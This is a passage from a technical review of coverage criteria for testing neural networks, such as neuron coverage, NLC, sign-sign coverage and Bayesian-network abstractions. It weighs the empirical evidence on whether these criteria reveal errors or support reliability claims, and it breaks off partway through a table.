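Taken literally, this does not produce useful classes. An image's coverage is a single number. If one image activates the first 50 neurons in a layer of 100 and another activates the other 50, both have 50% coverage but no active neurons in common. Similarity also doesn't divide inputs into separate classes, because 50% is similar to 51%, 51% to 52%, and so on up to 100%. In practice, DeepTest does not use these classes and looks for images that activate new neurons. Full neuron coverage then means that each neuron is activated by at least one test input. The sets of inputs that activate different neurons overlap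 heavily, so they are not a partition either.

To support the assumption, Tian and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each image's coverage and the steering angle that the network computes for it. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three were highly statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with many images. A correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks, so coverage gave almost no information about steering for two of the three networks. Even the high correlation for Epoch doesn't show whether coverage is related to the correctness of the steering angles.

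### How DeepTest searches for steering errors

DeepTest alters real photographs in nine ways. It changes their brightness or contrast, shifts, scales, shears, rotates or blurs them, or adds artificial fog or rain. A guided search combines these changes by applying two random transformations to a photograph and keeping the result if it activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated. The search retries successful transformations first, uses each image it keeps as a further starting point, and moves on after a set number of failures.

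The guided search raised coverage with relatively few images. In the convolutional part of Chauffeur, 100 original photographs covered 46% of the neurons, and 7,000 images with one transformation each covered 75%. The guided search covered 88% with 254 images. For Epoch, the figures were 25%, 41% and 51%, the last with 221 images. In one of Rambo's three subnetworks, however, the original photographs already covered 97% of the neurons, so few were left for the search to cover.

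Nobody had labelled the new images, so DeepTest judges them by a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a system's answers to related inputs should compare. A car should steer about the same way on a given stretch of road whether or not there is fog. DeepTest therefore reuses the label of the original photograph and accepts the network's answer if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original photograph, θₜ is the network's steering angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered photographs. λ sets the tolerance. Chauffeur had an MSE of 0.06, with steering angles scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 5, its answer counts as an error only if it differs from the human label by more than about 14 degrees.

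Some changes also alter the correct answer. For example, the original label may no longer apply after a 30-degree rotation. Tian and colleagues therefore excluded any simple transformation that changed the network's overall MSE by more than 0.03. This removes false alarms, but also any transformation that the network handles badly overall. They did not apply this filter to fog, rain or the guided search.

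| Altered images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

Tian and colleagues looked through the images and judged about 2% of the reported errors to be false alarms, in which the steering was safe.

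The guided search, the only part that used neuron coverage, found 13% of the errors. Almost two thirds of all the errors (4,112) came from testing Rambo in artificial fog, and anyone could have found them by adding fog to photographs, without measuring neuron coverage. These errors may well have one cause, so the total doesn't mean that the networks have thousands of separate faults. The total also depends on the tolerance, λ. For simple transformations, the number of errors falls from 23,391 with λ = 1 to 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10.

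Tian and colleagues still made use of the errors by retraining Epoch with some of the fog and rain images and testing it on others. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and improved slightly on the original photographs. These results show that training on images with bad weather helps, but they don't show that neuron coverage is useful.

### Finer measures and a network with three neurons

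Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron has ever passed the threshold. In 2018, Ma and others proposed a set of finer measures called DeepGauge. Most of these measures start from each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data.

- K-multisection coverage divides the range between these two values into k equal sections and counts the share of sections that the test reaches.
- Boundary coverage counts how many of the regions below the lowest and above the highest training value the test reaches. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions.
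- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes all of these, along with a criterion for pairs of neurons in successive layers.

A toy network shows that full coverage can mean little. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between −1 and 1. Each input feeds its own ReLU neuron, which outputs hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ). The network outputs "obstacle" if h₁ + h₂ − 3h₃ > 0. In reality, there is an obstacle whenever x₁ or x₂ is positive.

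| Input | Neuron outputs | Score | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | obstacle | obstacle |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | −3 | no obstacle | no obstacle |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | no obstacle | obstacle |

Together, the inputs in the first two rows activate all three neurons, which gives 100% neuron coverage, and the network answers both correctly. But they produce only two of the eight possible on-off combinations. The network errs only when the third neuron is on together with at least one of the others, which happens in neither test. If all permitted inputs are equally likely, the error probability is 7/24, or 29%. Ten random inputs would reveal an error with probability 0.97.

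Finer sections don't solve the problem. With ten sections per neuron and a training range from 0 to 1, the two tests reach six of the thirty sections. Eighteen inputs are enough to reach all thirty. Nine of them raise x₁ and x₂ together while x₃ stays negative, and the other nine raise x₃ while x₁ and x₂ stay negative. The network's output is correct for all eighteen. Boundary coverage stays at zero because no permitted input takes a neuron outside its training range. In general, a ReLU neuron that was off for at least one training image can never output less than its training minimum, so no input can reach its lower region.

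DeepCT, which Guo and colleagues also describe, would do better because it counts the on-off combinations that a test reaches within groups of neurons in the same layer. To cover every combination for pairs of neurons, the tester would have to switch on the first and third neurons together, and three quarters of the inputs that do so produce an error. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs with four combinations each, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable for larger groups.

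### Coverage and the quality of a test set

Whether real networks resemble this toy example is an empirical question. A simple correlation between coverage and errors found can be misleading, because adding any inputs to a test tends to raise both. Many early evaluations also used adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that can raise coverage because they are unusual, even if coverage is unrelated to errors.

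Guo and colleagues summarise 19 empirical studies published between 2019 and 2025. Li and others found in 2019 that tests with high coverage had revealed many errors largely because their inputs were adversarial. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between the coverage criteria and the misclassification rate. In 2024, Yan and others compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples, to remove the effect of size. The criteria based on neuron outputs again did not correlate with error detection. In 2025, Zhou and others counted violations of metamorphic relations instead. Some criteria correlated with these violations, but the correlations were not consistent across datasets, relations and test set sizes.

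In 2020, Harel-Canada and others examined what happens when a tool generates inputs to increase neuron coverage. They looked at how many errors the inputs revealed, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. An even spread matters because a hundred images that the network mistakes for cats reveal fewer kinds of error than a hundred that it mistakes for ten different things. They found that increasing neuron coverage can make the inputs worse in other respects, which casts doubt on it as a goal.

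Other researchers asked whether coverage is related to properties of the network itself. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examines robustness. In the published version, according to Guo and colleagues, Dong and others compared coverage with measures of how strongly small changes to an input affect the output, and found only a weak correlation. In 2024, Zheng and others found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness across groups of people.

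### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, agree that the existing criteria are poor, but blame the focus on single neurons. A neuron below the threshold can still influence the network's output, unlike a program statement that doesn't run. The neurons in a layer also work together, so their joint behaviour can change while each one stays within its usual range.

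The criterion NeuraL Coverage (NLC) measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread. It uses the variance of each neuron's outputs over the test set and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A layer with m neurons has m² such values, counting the variances. NLC averages their absolute values and adds up the averages of all layers. It has no threshold to choose and no maximum such as 100%. If new inputs would lower the value, NLC keeps the old one.

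Yuan and colleagues tested whether a varied test set scores higher on coverage criteria. They compared the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with noisy copies of only 100 of them. The table shows how much each set increased coverage of ResNet50, a common image classifier, beyond what the training images had reached. The first three rows are in percentage points.

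| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| Boundary coverage | 0 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The three older criteria all rank the real test images last, although these are by far the most varied. Only NLC puts them first.

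NLC also rose more for adversarial examples than for ordinary test images, while neuron coverage rose less. Boundary coverage rose for adversarial examples too, but because of the perturbations rather than the errors they caused. Yuan and colleagues showed this by adding similar perturbations to 1,000 images without changing the network's answers. With one of two attack methods, these harmless images raised boundary coverage in ResNet50 by 3.33 points, compared with zero for the full test set. NLC did not respond to the harmless perturbations in this way.

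This is good evidence that NLC describes variety better, at least for image classifiers, but varied inputs don't show that a network is correct. For the first two inputs to the toy network, every variance is 0.25 and every covariance is 0.25 or −0.25, so NLC is 0.25. This is the maximum, because a value between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Two correctly classified inputs therefore reach the highest possible NLC in a network that is wrong 29% of the time. Adding the input (1, 1, 1), which exposes the error, would lower NLC, so under this criterion it would contribute nothing.

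### Language models

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 64 used MNIST. Language models are mostly transformers, networks whose attention layers let the representation of each word depend on the other words in the text. One of the few criteria designed for them, MNCOVER (2022), adapts k-multisection coverage to attention layers. It records values for single words and pairs of words, and leaves out those it classifies as unimportant.

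In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing criteria on transformers, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which can hide a strong response to a single word, just as DeepTest's averages can hide a strong response to a pedestrian. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs, they started with 5,000 texts that the network classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it misclassified or 5,000 that it still classified correctly. In one example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led a network to judge two different questions equivalent, while changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect.

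Across all criteria and types of model, adding misclassified texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding texts with harmless changes. In encoder-only models such as BERT, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.6 points with the misclassified texts and by 2.4 with the others. The difference was larger in decoder-only models such as Llama 2, at 4.1 points against 1.9. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to judge from coverage whether a new input has exposed an error.

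The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and classification model, real texts had higher coverage than altered copies of a small selection. In 30 of 33, texts from two classes had higher coverage than the same number of texts from one class. NLC, however, ranked the texts correctly for only one of three models. A version that skips inputs that would lower the value ranked them correctly for two, but its result depends on the order of the texts.

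This is almost the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found for images. One reason may be that Ren and colleagues measured the total coverage of each test set, while Yuan and colleagues measured only what it added to the coverage of the training data. If the training images already cover the ordinary behaviour, the inputs that add coverage will mostly be unusual ones, such as noisy copies. A tester who wants to use coverage as a measure of variety would first have to choose between total and added coverage, and also choose a threshold. The same 5,000 texts cover 97% of the neurons in Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75.

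The models in this experiment date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most a few billion parameters. The size of current models is also a practical obstacle for NLC, because a single layer with 4,096 neurons requires nearly 17 million variances and covariances.

### Guiding a search and supporting a claim

A tool that uses coverage to search for failures needs only to find some, and each failure counts regardless of how the tool found it. Yuan and colleagues compared coverage criteria for this purpose by repeatedly altering 1,000 images and keeping those that increased coverage. The table shows how many of the images kept for ResNet50 were misclassified. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

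| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| K-multisection | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Combinations of the most active neurons | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Single-neuron criteria did worse than no guidance, mainly because the search rarely found an image that increased them. NLC nearly doubled the number of errors found on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet its errors also covered more classes than the unguided search's (732 against 595). The comparison is not entirely even, because a guided search could try up to 50 changes before it kept an image, while the unguided search kept the first one. But only the guided searches had to reject images that had changed too much.

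In language models, tests guided by single-neuron criteria found only slightly more adversarial examples. Ren and colleagues report an increase of 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction. Two 2020 studies surveyed by Guo and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks, which aim directly at errors, revealed more of them than coverage-guided tools did. Retraining on the errors from one kind of tool also did not remove those found by the other. The evidence therefore supports using some layer-wise criteria to guide the search, but not neuron coverage in its original form.

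A claim about reliability requires much more, because it concerns untested inputs. High coverage would have to make undiscovered errors less likely, and the experiments with BERT show that it does not. At a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 correctly classified texts reached 100% neuron coverage. Ren and colleagues then slightly altered those texts to produce 5,000 misclassified ones, all of which a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed. Yuan and colleagues likewise report that the CIFAR-10 training images alone reach 100% coverage in a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2, and they warn against treating full coverage as proof that a test has revealed all of a network's behaviour.

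Tests that a tool has chosen for their coverage can't support the statistical claim either. The zero-failure bound requires random inputs from the operational distribution, and a search that targets inactive neurons is designed to depart from that distribution. DeepTest's guided search found 820 errors, but that count is not an estimate of how often a car would steer wrongly on the road, and a count of zero would not have been one either.

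Coverage can still help to check one assumption behind the bound, that the test images resemble those in service. Suppose a particular neuron stays inactive for 3,000 random test images. If the service images are similar, then at 95% confidence it should be active for fewer than one in a thousand of them. If it is active for one in fifty, the service images probably contain something that the test images did not. With thousands of neurons, the tester would need a stricter limit to avoid false alarms. In 2023, Rossolini and others proposed a related monitor that checks during operation whether neurons' outputs leave their training range and converts the deviations into a confidence score. But inputs can also change without activating any new neuron. If the toy network had been tested only on inputs like the first two and then received (1, 1, 1) in service, each neuron would output a value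 it had already produced during the test, and the network would miss the obstacle.

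## Covering relations between neurons in successive layers

Full neuron coverage missed the error in the toy network with three neurons because it does not record how neurons affect the next layer. Two proposals try to cover these effects. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts a rule for aviation software to pairs of neurons in successive layers. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) reduces each layer to a few features and estimates how they depend on the features of the previous layer.

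### A rule for conditions and decisions

The aviation standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, for the most critical software. A decision is a logical expression that determines what a program does next, and its conditions are the true-or-false statements that it combines. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own while the others stay the same. Suppose a train should brake if it detects an obstacle or passes a red signal, provided that it is moving. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

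| Test | Obstacle | Red signal | Moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in the signal, and tests 3 and 4 only in the movement. If a programmer had written "and" instead of "or", tests 2 and 3 would reveal the mistake.

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the preceding layer as its conditions. They call a neuron's sign positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, so that ReLU passes the sum on unchanged, and negative otherwise. A pair consists of one condition neuron and one decision neuron, and covering it takes two inputs. The final version of the work, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, defines four criteria:

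| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | changes sign |
| Value-sign, or distance-sign | changes value, keeps sign | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | changes value, keeps sign |
| Value-value, or distance-value | changes value, keeps sign | changes value, keeps sign |

All other neurons in the condition neuron's layer must keep their signs. The tester decides how large a change in value has to be to count, for example a doubling.

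Sign-sign coverage would have exposed the error in the three-neuron network. To cover the pair formed by the third neuron and the network's answer, a tester needs two inputs that get different answers and differ in the sign of the third neuron but not of the other two. If the first two neurons are off, the answer is "no obstacle" whether or not the third is on. So at least one of them must be on, which means there is an obstacle, and the network must stop reporting it when the third neuron switches on. The inputs (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1) meet these conditions, and the network misclassifies the second.

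Tests that cover every pair can still miss other errors. Suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, each with its own ReLU neuron (h₁ and h₂), and reports an obstacle if h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is positive. There is actually an obstacle whenever either input is positive. The inputs (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) cover both pairs, and the network classifies all three correctly. The signs interact correctly, but the constant 0.5 is too large, so the network misses every obstacle for which h₁ + h₂ is 0.5 or less. These missed obstacles make up 28% of all inputs if inputs are equally likely.

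### One pair in numbers

Sun and colleagues illustrate sign-sign coverage with the earlier toy network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They cover the pair consisting of the first neuron in each hidden layer. The weights into the decision neuron are 2, −7 and 1.

| Input | Sums in the first hidden layer | Outputs after ReLU | Sum of the decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
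| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | −7 × 2 = −14 |

The first neuron changes sign, the other two keep theirs (zero counts as positive), and the decision neuron changes sign. By definition, these inputs cover the pair, but the first neuron did not cause the decision neuron's sign change. Switching it off only lowers the decision neuron's sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The −14 comes entirely from the middle neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2 without a change of sign.

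Nothing similar can happen in the braking program, because a condition that stays true has not changed. A neuron's value can change while its sign stays the same, so sign-sign coverage does not establish the independent effect that Sun and colleagues attribute to it.

Value-value coverage has a similar problem. For the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), the third neuron of the second hidden layer falls from 8 to 2.7 without changing sign, and all neurons in the first hidden layer keep their signs. With suitable thresholds, Sun and colleagues count the third neuron's pairs with all three first-layer neurons as covered. But the middle first-layer neuron outputs zero for both inputs, so it contributes nothing. A change by a factor of about 3 counts as significant in this example, whereas the experiments require a factor of 5. Sun and colleagues acknowledge choosing such thresholds empirically.

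A test can also reveal less about a network than about the train. The train's specification states when it should brake, so a tester can check every decision. In a network, nobody knows what value a hidden neuron should have, and its dependence on the preceding layer is a formula that anyone can read from the weights. The tester can therefore check only the network's final answer.

### Solving for a second input

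Two ordinary photographs usually differ in the signs of many neurons, so a tester is unlikely to find suitable pairs in a collection. Sun and colleagues instead construct each pair from an existing image. They fix the signs of the neurons up to the condition neuron's layer, except the one that should change. With these signs fixed, the sums depend linearly on the pixels, so all the requirements become linear inequalities. A linear programming solver then finds the input that satisfies them with the smallest change to the image, measured by the pixel that changes most.

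In the toy network, suppose the starting input is (0.5, 0.2) and the target pair is the third neuron of the first hidden layer (the condition neuron) and the second neuron of the next layer (the decision neuron). Their sums at this input are −0.3 and 6.6. The new input (a, b) must satisfy b − a ≥ 0 to switch the condition neuron on and 17a − 2b < 0 to switch the decision neuron off. The nearest solution lies just beyond (0.07, 0.63), a change of about 0.43 in each coordinate.

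The program then compares the network's answers for the two images and records an adversarial example if the images are close together but the answers differ. This check requires no new label, but it misses any mistake that the network makes on both images.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built this into a search tool called DeepConcolic. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving formulas to find new ones. DeepConcolic runs the network on its current images and looks for an unmet coverage requirement that one of them nearly satisfies. For sign-sign coverage, it picks the condition neuron whose sum is closest to zero, after adjusting for differences between layers. It then solves for a new image, keeps that image if it is close enough to one with a known classification,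 and repeats until it has met the requirements or used up its budget.

Measuring these criteria requires only the neurons' values, so it is greybox testing as Guo and colleagues use the term. Generating the tests requires the weights, and Sun and colleagues call their whole method white-box.

Linear programming returns an input pair whenever one exists for the chosen starting image and signs, although they state this without that restriction. The solver also fixes the signs in earlier layers, which the criterion does not require, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that no pair exists. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* notes that deciding whether any test set can meet such a requirement is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

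### Coverage reached and errors found

Sun and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers, each with three to five hidden layers and at least 97% accuracy. The table shows the range of results across the ten networks.

| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial examples among test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
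| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

The high value-sign coverage is less impressive than it looks. To save time, Sun and colleagues did not specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change. Without that requirement, a single test pair can cover a decision neuron's relations with every neuron in the preceding layer.

Each linear program took between half a second and a second on a laptop, but the number of pairs between two layers is the product of their sizes. The largest of the ten networks has 378 hidden neurons and 23,602 pairs, including those with the output layer. At the measured speeds, solving one program per pair would take about four and three quarter hours. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried testing, for each decision neuron, only the ten conditions with the largest weights, which would leave 3,120 pairs in this network. Coverage and the share of adversarial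 examples changed by only a few percentage points.

For larger networks, they replaced linear programming with a search that follows the network's gradient. On CIFAR-10, the search covered more than 90% of the sign-sign requirements, and 84% of the generated tests were adversarial. On VGG16, a large classifier of photographs, they sampled only 2,000 pairs and used small groups of neurons as conditions. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, including an image of a traffic light that the network classified as a lipstick.

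These percentages depend heavily on how the tool generates its images. In the earlier experiments with DeepConcolic, only 0.02% of the sign-sign tests on MNIST and 0.36% on CIFAR-10 were adversarial. For plain neuron coverage, the shares were higher, at 13.93% and 0.79%. The networks and settings differed, but the rise to 84% on CIFAR-10 is probably due in large part to the new search, which starts with the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique for making a network err. A high share of adversarial examples is therefore poor evidence that the coverage criterion itself helps find errors.

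Another experiment compared two convolutional digit classifiers, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. About 1.5% of the tests were adversarial for the larger network and about 7% for the smaller, and a separate attack confirmed that the smaller one was more vulnerable. Sign-sign coverage of the tested neuron pairs did not reflect this difference, at 99.7% for the larger network and 100% for the smaller.

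Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, judged that the criteria required too much computation for their main study of coverage and errors. In a small experiment on VGG-16 with test sets of equal size, sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs tended to have lower sign-sign coverage (correlation −0.54).

Sun and colleagues also argue that sign-sign coverage measures the variety of a test set. They started with all the test images of the digit 0, then added those of 1, and so on up to 9. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with only the images of 0, while sign-sign coverage rose roughly in proportion to the number of digits. But each step also added about a thousand images, so part of this rise may come from the larger test set.

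### Pairs that no test can reach

If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, as in the first description of the toy network, the input (0, −1) from the worked example is not allowed. The first neuron's sum, 4a + b, can never be negative, so no test can cover any of its three pairs. The middle neuron never outputs a value above zero, so the first neuron of the next layer cannot become negative either, which rules out two more pairs. At least five of the nine pairs therefore cannot be covered, and a test set with 44% coverage may already cover every pair that can be.

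In a real network, the tester cannot tell which uncovered pairs are impossible and which the solver failed to cover. The difference matters for a coverage claim because an uncovered pair may be harmless or may involve behaviour that the test has overlooked. The solver may also cover a pair with an image that no camera would produce, since the distance limit only keeps the new image close to an old one.

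*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), a guide to DeepConcolic, shows how slowly coverage can grow under the strict criterion. The first new test raised sign-sign coverage to 0.00086%, and ten tests raised it to 0.0034%. A relaxed search, which lets several condition neurons change at once, reached 1.37% with ten tests. But it drops the requirement that a single neuron change sign while the rest keep theirs, which was the reason for borrowing from MC/DC.

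Grouping neurons is another way to reduce the number of pairs. Usman and colleagues use as groups the feature maps, which are the grids of values that single convolutional filters produce, to apply the criteria to large models. But Sun and colleagues define a group as changing sign only if every neuron in it does, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes too restrictive. Guo and colleagues describe a criterion, NPC, that uses an explanation method to find the neurons that matter most for an answer and connects them across layers into paths. NPC leaves far fewer relations to test, but its result depends on the explanation method.

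The number of pairs remains a problem in recent work. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still defines the conditions of a neuron as all the neurons in the preceding layer that can influence it. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) is more selective. Its tool, PyCT, runs the network's Python code and stores each number with a formula that expresses it in terms of the input. Whenever the code compares two values, a solver can look for an input that would reverse the result. Since a network performs many comparisons, the method ranks them by their influence on the final answer and solves the most influential first. This search for errors stops when it finds a counterexample, runs out of comparisons or exhausts its budget, and its result does not depend on covering a given share of the network.

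Sun and colleagues defend their criteria as a compromise between neuron coverage, which is too easy to satisfy, and coverage of every activation pattern, which is infeasible. They also expect the results to contribute to a safety case as evidence of robustness. This is a more modest claim than reliability in use, and it is close to the preliminary role that Peleska and colleagues give to structural coverage.

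### Features, intervals and probabilities

Berthier and colleagues argue that tests should cover the features each layer has learned rather than individual neurons, because a single neuron has no clear meaning. Their extension of DeepConcolic summarises a classifier as a Bayesian network, a model that uses probability tables to describe how variables depend on one another.

To build it, a program runs the training images through the classifier and records the sums of the neurons in selected layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted combinations of neurons that vary most across the images, and each combination becomes a feature. A related technique, independent component analysis, can replace PCA. The program divides each feature's range into intervals that have equal widths, contain equal numbers of images, or have boundaries where images are scarce. It can add two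 open-ended intervals for values outside the training range.

Finally, for each feature in the first selected layer, the program records the share of images in each interval. For each feature in a later layer, it records these shares separately for every combination of intervals in the previous layer. With two features per layer and two intervals per feature, there are four such combinations, so each later feature has a table with eight entries.

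Every image falls into exactly one interval of each feature, so the combinations of intervals divide the inputs into non-overlapping classes. The tester multiplies the relevant table entries to get the probability of a class. The Bremen method can estimate this probability only by counting the images in the class, whereas the tables can assign a positive probability even to a combination not yet seen in any image.

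However, the multiplication assumes that features in the same layer are independent given the features in the preceding layer, and that first-layer features are simply independent. PCA only makes features uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose two first-layer features can each be low, middle or high, and only four combinations occur, equally often: low-middle, high-middle, middle-low and middle-high. The features are uncorrelated, and each is in the middle for half of the images. The model therefore gives middle-middle a probability of 0.25, although it never occurs, and high-middle a probability of 0.125, half its true value. The probabilities also describe the images used for counting, so they apply to real operation only if those images represent it.

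Berthier and colleagues use this last point. A tester can keep the same features and intervals, fill in a second set of tables from images collected in service, and compare it with the first. A difference suggests that the distribution has changed.

### Coverage from the tables

Feature coverage is the average share of each feature's intervals that the test images reach with at least a small probability ε. Feature-dependence coverage is the same average for the entries of the conditional tables, which makes it the counterpart of MC/DC. In an example by Berthier and colleagues, four later features each have a table with eight entries. The test images cover every entry in two tables and all but one in each of the other two, so feature-dependence coverage is (1 + 1 + 7/8 + 7/8)/4 = 15/16, or about 94%. Feature coverage is 100% because every interval occurs in some combination.

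If an interval itself is too rare, its entries count as covered to avoid penalising the same gap twice. Feature-dependence coverage can therefore reach 100% even when the test misses whole intervals. Berthier and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying them.

They generated tests for a digit classifier with eight convolutional filters, a dense layer of 42 neurons and an accuracy of about 98%. For each measure, they did 360 runs of up to 100 steps, starting with 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images and varying the features and intervals. In the feature coverage runs, between 10% and 60% of the steps produced a new test. Coverage rose in jumps, often stayed level for many steps, and did not correlate with the number of new tests. Most adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 steps, and most came from runs with the open-ended intervals. Many of the feature-dependence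 coverage runs ended early, some because the program had already tried every available combination of target and starting image.

The generated images often missed their target interval, and Berthier and colleagues accept that their method may never converge. They attribute the misses to the information lost in reducing neurons to features. Another possible cause is that the published constraints set no upper limit on a neuron's output. They require only that the output be at least zero and at least the neuron's weighted sum, so the solver may assign an output of 5 where the real ReLU would turn a sum of −2 into zero. Requiring the other features to keep their original values brought the images closer to their targets, but it barely helped in a second network with max pooling.

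The number of interval combinations largely determines what coverage a test set can reach. With three features per layer and five intervals per feature, the preceding layer has 125 combinations. With ten features it has 9.8 million, and all 60,000 MNIST training images could cover at most 0.6% of them. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and recommend using few features and intervals. A tester can therefore raise coverage without running more tests by choosing a coarser model.

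Many table entries should also stay empty. If the features in one layer clearly indicate a zero, a good classifier will not produce features typical of a seven in the next layer. Berthier and colleagues interpret an empty entry as a missing training example, but it may equally be a combination of features that the network correctly never produces.

A coarse model also loses information. PCA keeps the combinations of neurons that vary most across the training images, which may not be the ones that matter for rare dangers. A neuron that outputs 10 for one image in 10,000 and 0 for the rest has a variance of about 0.01, while one that outputs 0 for half of the images and 1 for the other half has a variance of 0.25. Unless the first neuron varies together with others, PCA will tend to drop it, and an image that activates it may then fall into the same class as ordinary images.

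Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, tried to identify which features matter most. The method disturbs one feature at a time, recomputes the probabilities and weights the feature by how much they change. As a check, Alshareef added a node that predicts the classifier's answer, and found that disturbing some features affected the node's accuracy more than disturbing others. The weights determine how much each feature contributes to coverage and which features the test generator targets first.

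Alshareef reports that the weighted measures gave higher coverage than the original ones and remained effective at finding adversarial examples. Weighting changes how coverage is calculated, so the higher coverage does not mean that the tests were more thorough. Suppose three features have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a set of test images covers the first two completely and half of the third. Its coverage is 83% without weights and 95% with them.

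Neither Berthier and colleagues nor Alshareef reports whether the classifier errs more often on combinations of intervals that a test has rarely reached. Testers could check this by grouping a fresh random sample of labelled images by combination and comparing the error rates of common and rare combinations. If the rare ones had clearly higher error rates, testers could use the tables to decide which combinations need more images.

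## Proving properties of regions defined by neuron activation patterns

A test that reaches a new combination of neuron states checks only one input with that combination, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every such input. This is possible because a ReLU network computes a single affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) for all inputs that switch on the same neurons. Since 2019, researchers have used this to prove that every input with a given activation pattern receives the same class. Such a proof could replace part of a statistical test, but it does not show that the class is correct.

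### Two neurons in the plane

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) illustrates the regions with a small network. A simplified version has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y). Its output is "obstacle" if h₁ − 0.5h₂ is positive. The first neuron switches on or off along the line y = x and the second along y = −x. These two diagonals cut the square of inputs into four equal triangles.

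| h₁ | h₂ | Triangle | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | bottom | x − y | always "obstacle" |
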